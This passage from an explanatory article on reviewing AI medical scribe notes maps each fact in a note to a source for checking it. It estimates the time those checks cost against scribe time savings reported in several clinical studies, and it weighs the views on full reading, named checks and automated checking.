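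| Whether he still takes a drug (lisinopril) | The patient, with the pharmacy record as a cross-check | Only if the doctor stopped the drug herself at this visit | "Lisinopril, current use not established" | Guidance: medication reconciliation |
| Allergies | The patient's direct answer, compared with the chart | Straight after the visit, and only for what he said | "Allergy status not established" | Guidance: experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive |
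| A symptom he reported (tightness) | The audio, or his whole answer in the transcript | The same day, if she remembers his words | "Chest symptoms not established" | Data: Fox and colleagues found false denials by comparing notes with transcripts |
| A denial nobody gave (fainting) | The audio or a complete transcript | Never to keep the denial, but doubt is enough to delete it | "Fainting not established", or nothing | Data: the Ontario evaluation |
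| A drug proposed but not started (atorvastatin) | The list of orders | The same day, because it was her decision | "Atorvastatin discussed, decision not established" | Reasoning |
| A test not yet done (ECG) | The result itself | The same day | "ECG advised, completion not established" | Reasoning |
| Family history left out (father) | The full audio, or the patient | To add what she remembers, but not to show that nothing else is missing | "Family history not established" | Data: Asgari and colleagues' doctors found omissions by checking every transcript sentence |

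The advice in the rows marked "reasoning" isn't necessarily weaker. The audit found that scribes record planned tests as done, and it seems obvious that a missing result would expose the error, but nobody has measured how often doctors who look at the results catch it.

The doctor may also need to follow up on facts marked "not established". She can sign a note with an unknown family history, but she should phone the man about his chest symptoms before relying on a note that doesn't record them.

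The patient is a source in four of the eight rows, and he may notice mistakes in the note without being asked. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports Healthwatch England's warning that patients are often the ones who spot errors. In one of its cases, a summary omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient reading such a summary might remember the instruction, but might instead rely on the summary and run out of tablets.

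### What the checks cost, and what scribes save

Suppose a doctor reviews 20 notes a day, each 400 words long, and reads 240 words a minute. Reading them all takes 8,000 ÷ 240, or about 33 minutes. Eight source checks per note at ten seconds each take 80 seconds, which adds about 27 minutes over the day. The total is an hour, or three minutes a note.

Real reviews could easily take longer. Ten seconds is enough to glance at a drug list on the same screen, but not to find a passage of audio or phone a patient. Notes may also be longer than 400 words. Harvey and colleagues found an average length of 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, among frequent scribe users in Hawaii. Reading 20 notes of that length would take about 85 minutes, though some of the text may be lists and templates that the doctor doesn't need to reread. But many visits involve no new drug or test and would need fewer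 than eight checks.

Studies of scribes generally measure the time saved after whatever review the doctors already do. If a clinic's doctors already read every draft in full, the clinic needs only the extra 27 minutes, but if they skim the drafts, it also needs time for reading them in full.

The randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Relative to the control group, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and didn't change significantly with DAX Copilot. 24x7 Magazine reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds in each, almost as long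 as eight checks take.

A second randomised trial, from the University of Wisconsin, found a larger effect. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe's maker provided no funding. Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, in a post republished by OncoDaily, puts the savings across the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He warns that some may be overestimates because the researchers relied on the record system's activity data, which can miss editing in a separate app.

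The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five US academic health systems with 6,772 who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, those with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation. The reduction was 26.9 minutes in primary care and 27.3 minutes among clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits. The study was observational, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

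Two other studies allow a per-note comparison. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency physicians saved 72.6 seconds per encounter. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, cites a study of 3,442 physicians in which time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for nonusers.

The table converts these savings into ten-second checks. The two rows from the JAMA study assume 20 notes in eight scheduled hours.

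| Study and group | Time saved per note | Whole checks it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues, frequent users | 91 seconds | 9 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, scribe used in at least half of visits | 82 seconds | 8 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 73 seconds | 7 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, everyone given a scribe | 48 seconds | 4 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 23 seconds | 2 |
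| *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, 3,442 physicians | About 12 seconds | 1 |

On these figures, a frequent user could make about eight checks per note without finishing the day later than before adopting the scribe. An average adopter could make four or five, enough to cover doses, drug status, allergies and new orders. But the Hawaii figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the average adopter in the JAMA study didn't use the scribe at every visit, so the saving per scribe-drafted note was probably more than 48 seconds.

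*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care encounter without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. However, encounters with a scribe weren't significantly shorter overall.

The emergency department figures also suggest that current practice leaves little time for review. With a scribe, physicians there spent an average of 173 seconds documenting each encounter during their shifts. Fully reading a 400-word draft and making eight checks would take 180 seconds, which exceeds that average even before any editing.

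In the JAMA study, total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, and documentation time fell by more. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the difference to check documentation for accuracy or answer patients' messages, but they didn't measure this. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly, so a clinic that adds checks without making time for them could make its doctors work later.

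Rebecca Andrews, a UConn Health physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, thinks reviewing notes already takes up the time AI scribes saved. She also warns that doctors who are expected to be more efficient may get more work and less protected time to check notes.

### Where each view would dispute the table

Supporters of a full read would object that an invented draft contains only the errors its inventor thought of. TechTarget reports an error that no row would catch. When a patient of Andrews's said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. *AI scribes in practice*, from the Australian medical defence organisation Avant, quotes a clinician whose scribe recorded an examination they hadn't performed, probably by extrapolating from one or two neurological findings described aloud. If that was an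 in-person visit, only the clinician could catch the error.

They might also find the table too strict about relying on memory, since clinicians have always written notes from memory and those notes are far from perfect. In the model-based audit of clinicians' own notes described earlier, Fox and colleagues found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in another. The models applied a stricter standard than ordinary clinical documentation, but the table is also stricter because it requires a source for every dose.

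Supporters of named checks would probably keep the rows on drugs, allergies and orders and argue about the rest. Tracing each of the many denials to the transcript would use up the time set aside for checking doses. Supporters may also disagree about whether a denial of fainting is worth correcting when the patient was never asked about it. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some supporters would also want the atorvastatin and the ECG checked against the orders rather than from memory, because looking takes seconds and a tired doctor can confuse two patients.

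People who want to move checking away from the doctor would argue that she shouldn't spend 27 minutes a day on comparisons a computer could make. The record system already holds the orders and results, so it could flag "started atorvastatin" when no prescription exists. A supplier could stop its scribe from writing denials that the transcript doesn't support. Andrews wants clinicians and suppliers to share accountability for accuracy, which would give suppliers more reason to make such changes. A pharmacist or pharmacy technician could remove lisinopril from the chart before the visit, so the software has a correct list to compare with. Someone would still have to phone the man about his allergies, but a nurse could do it.
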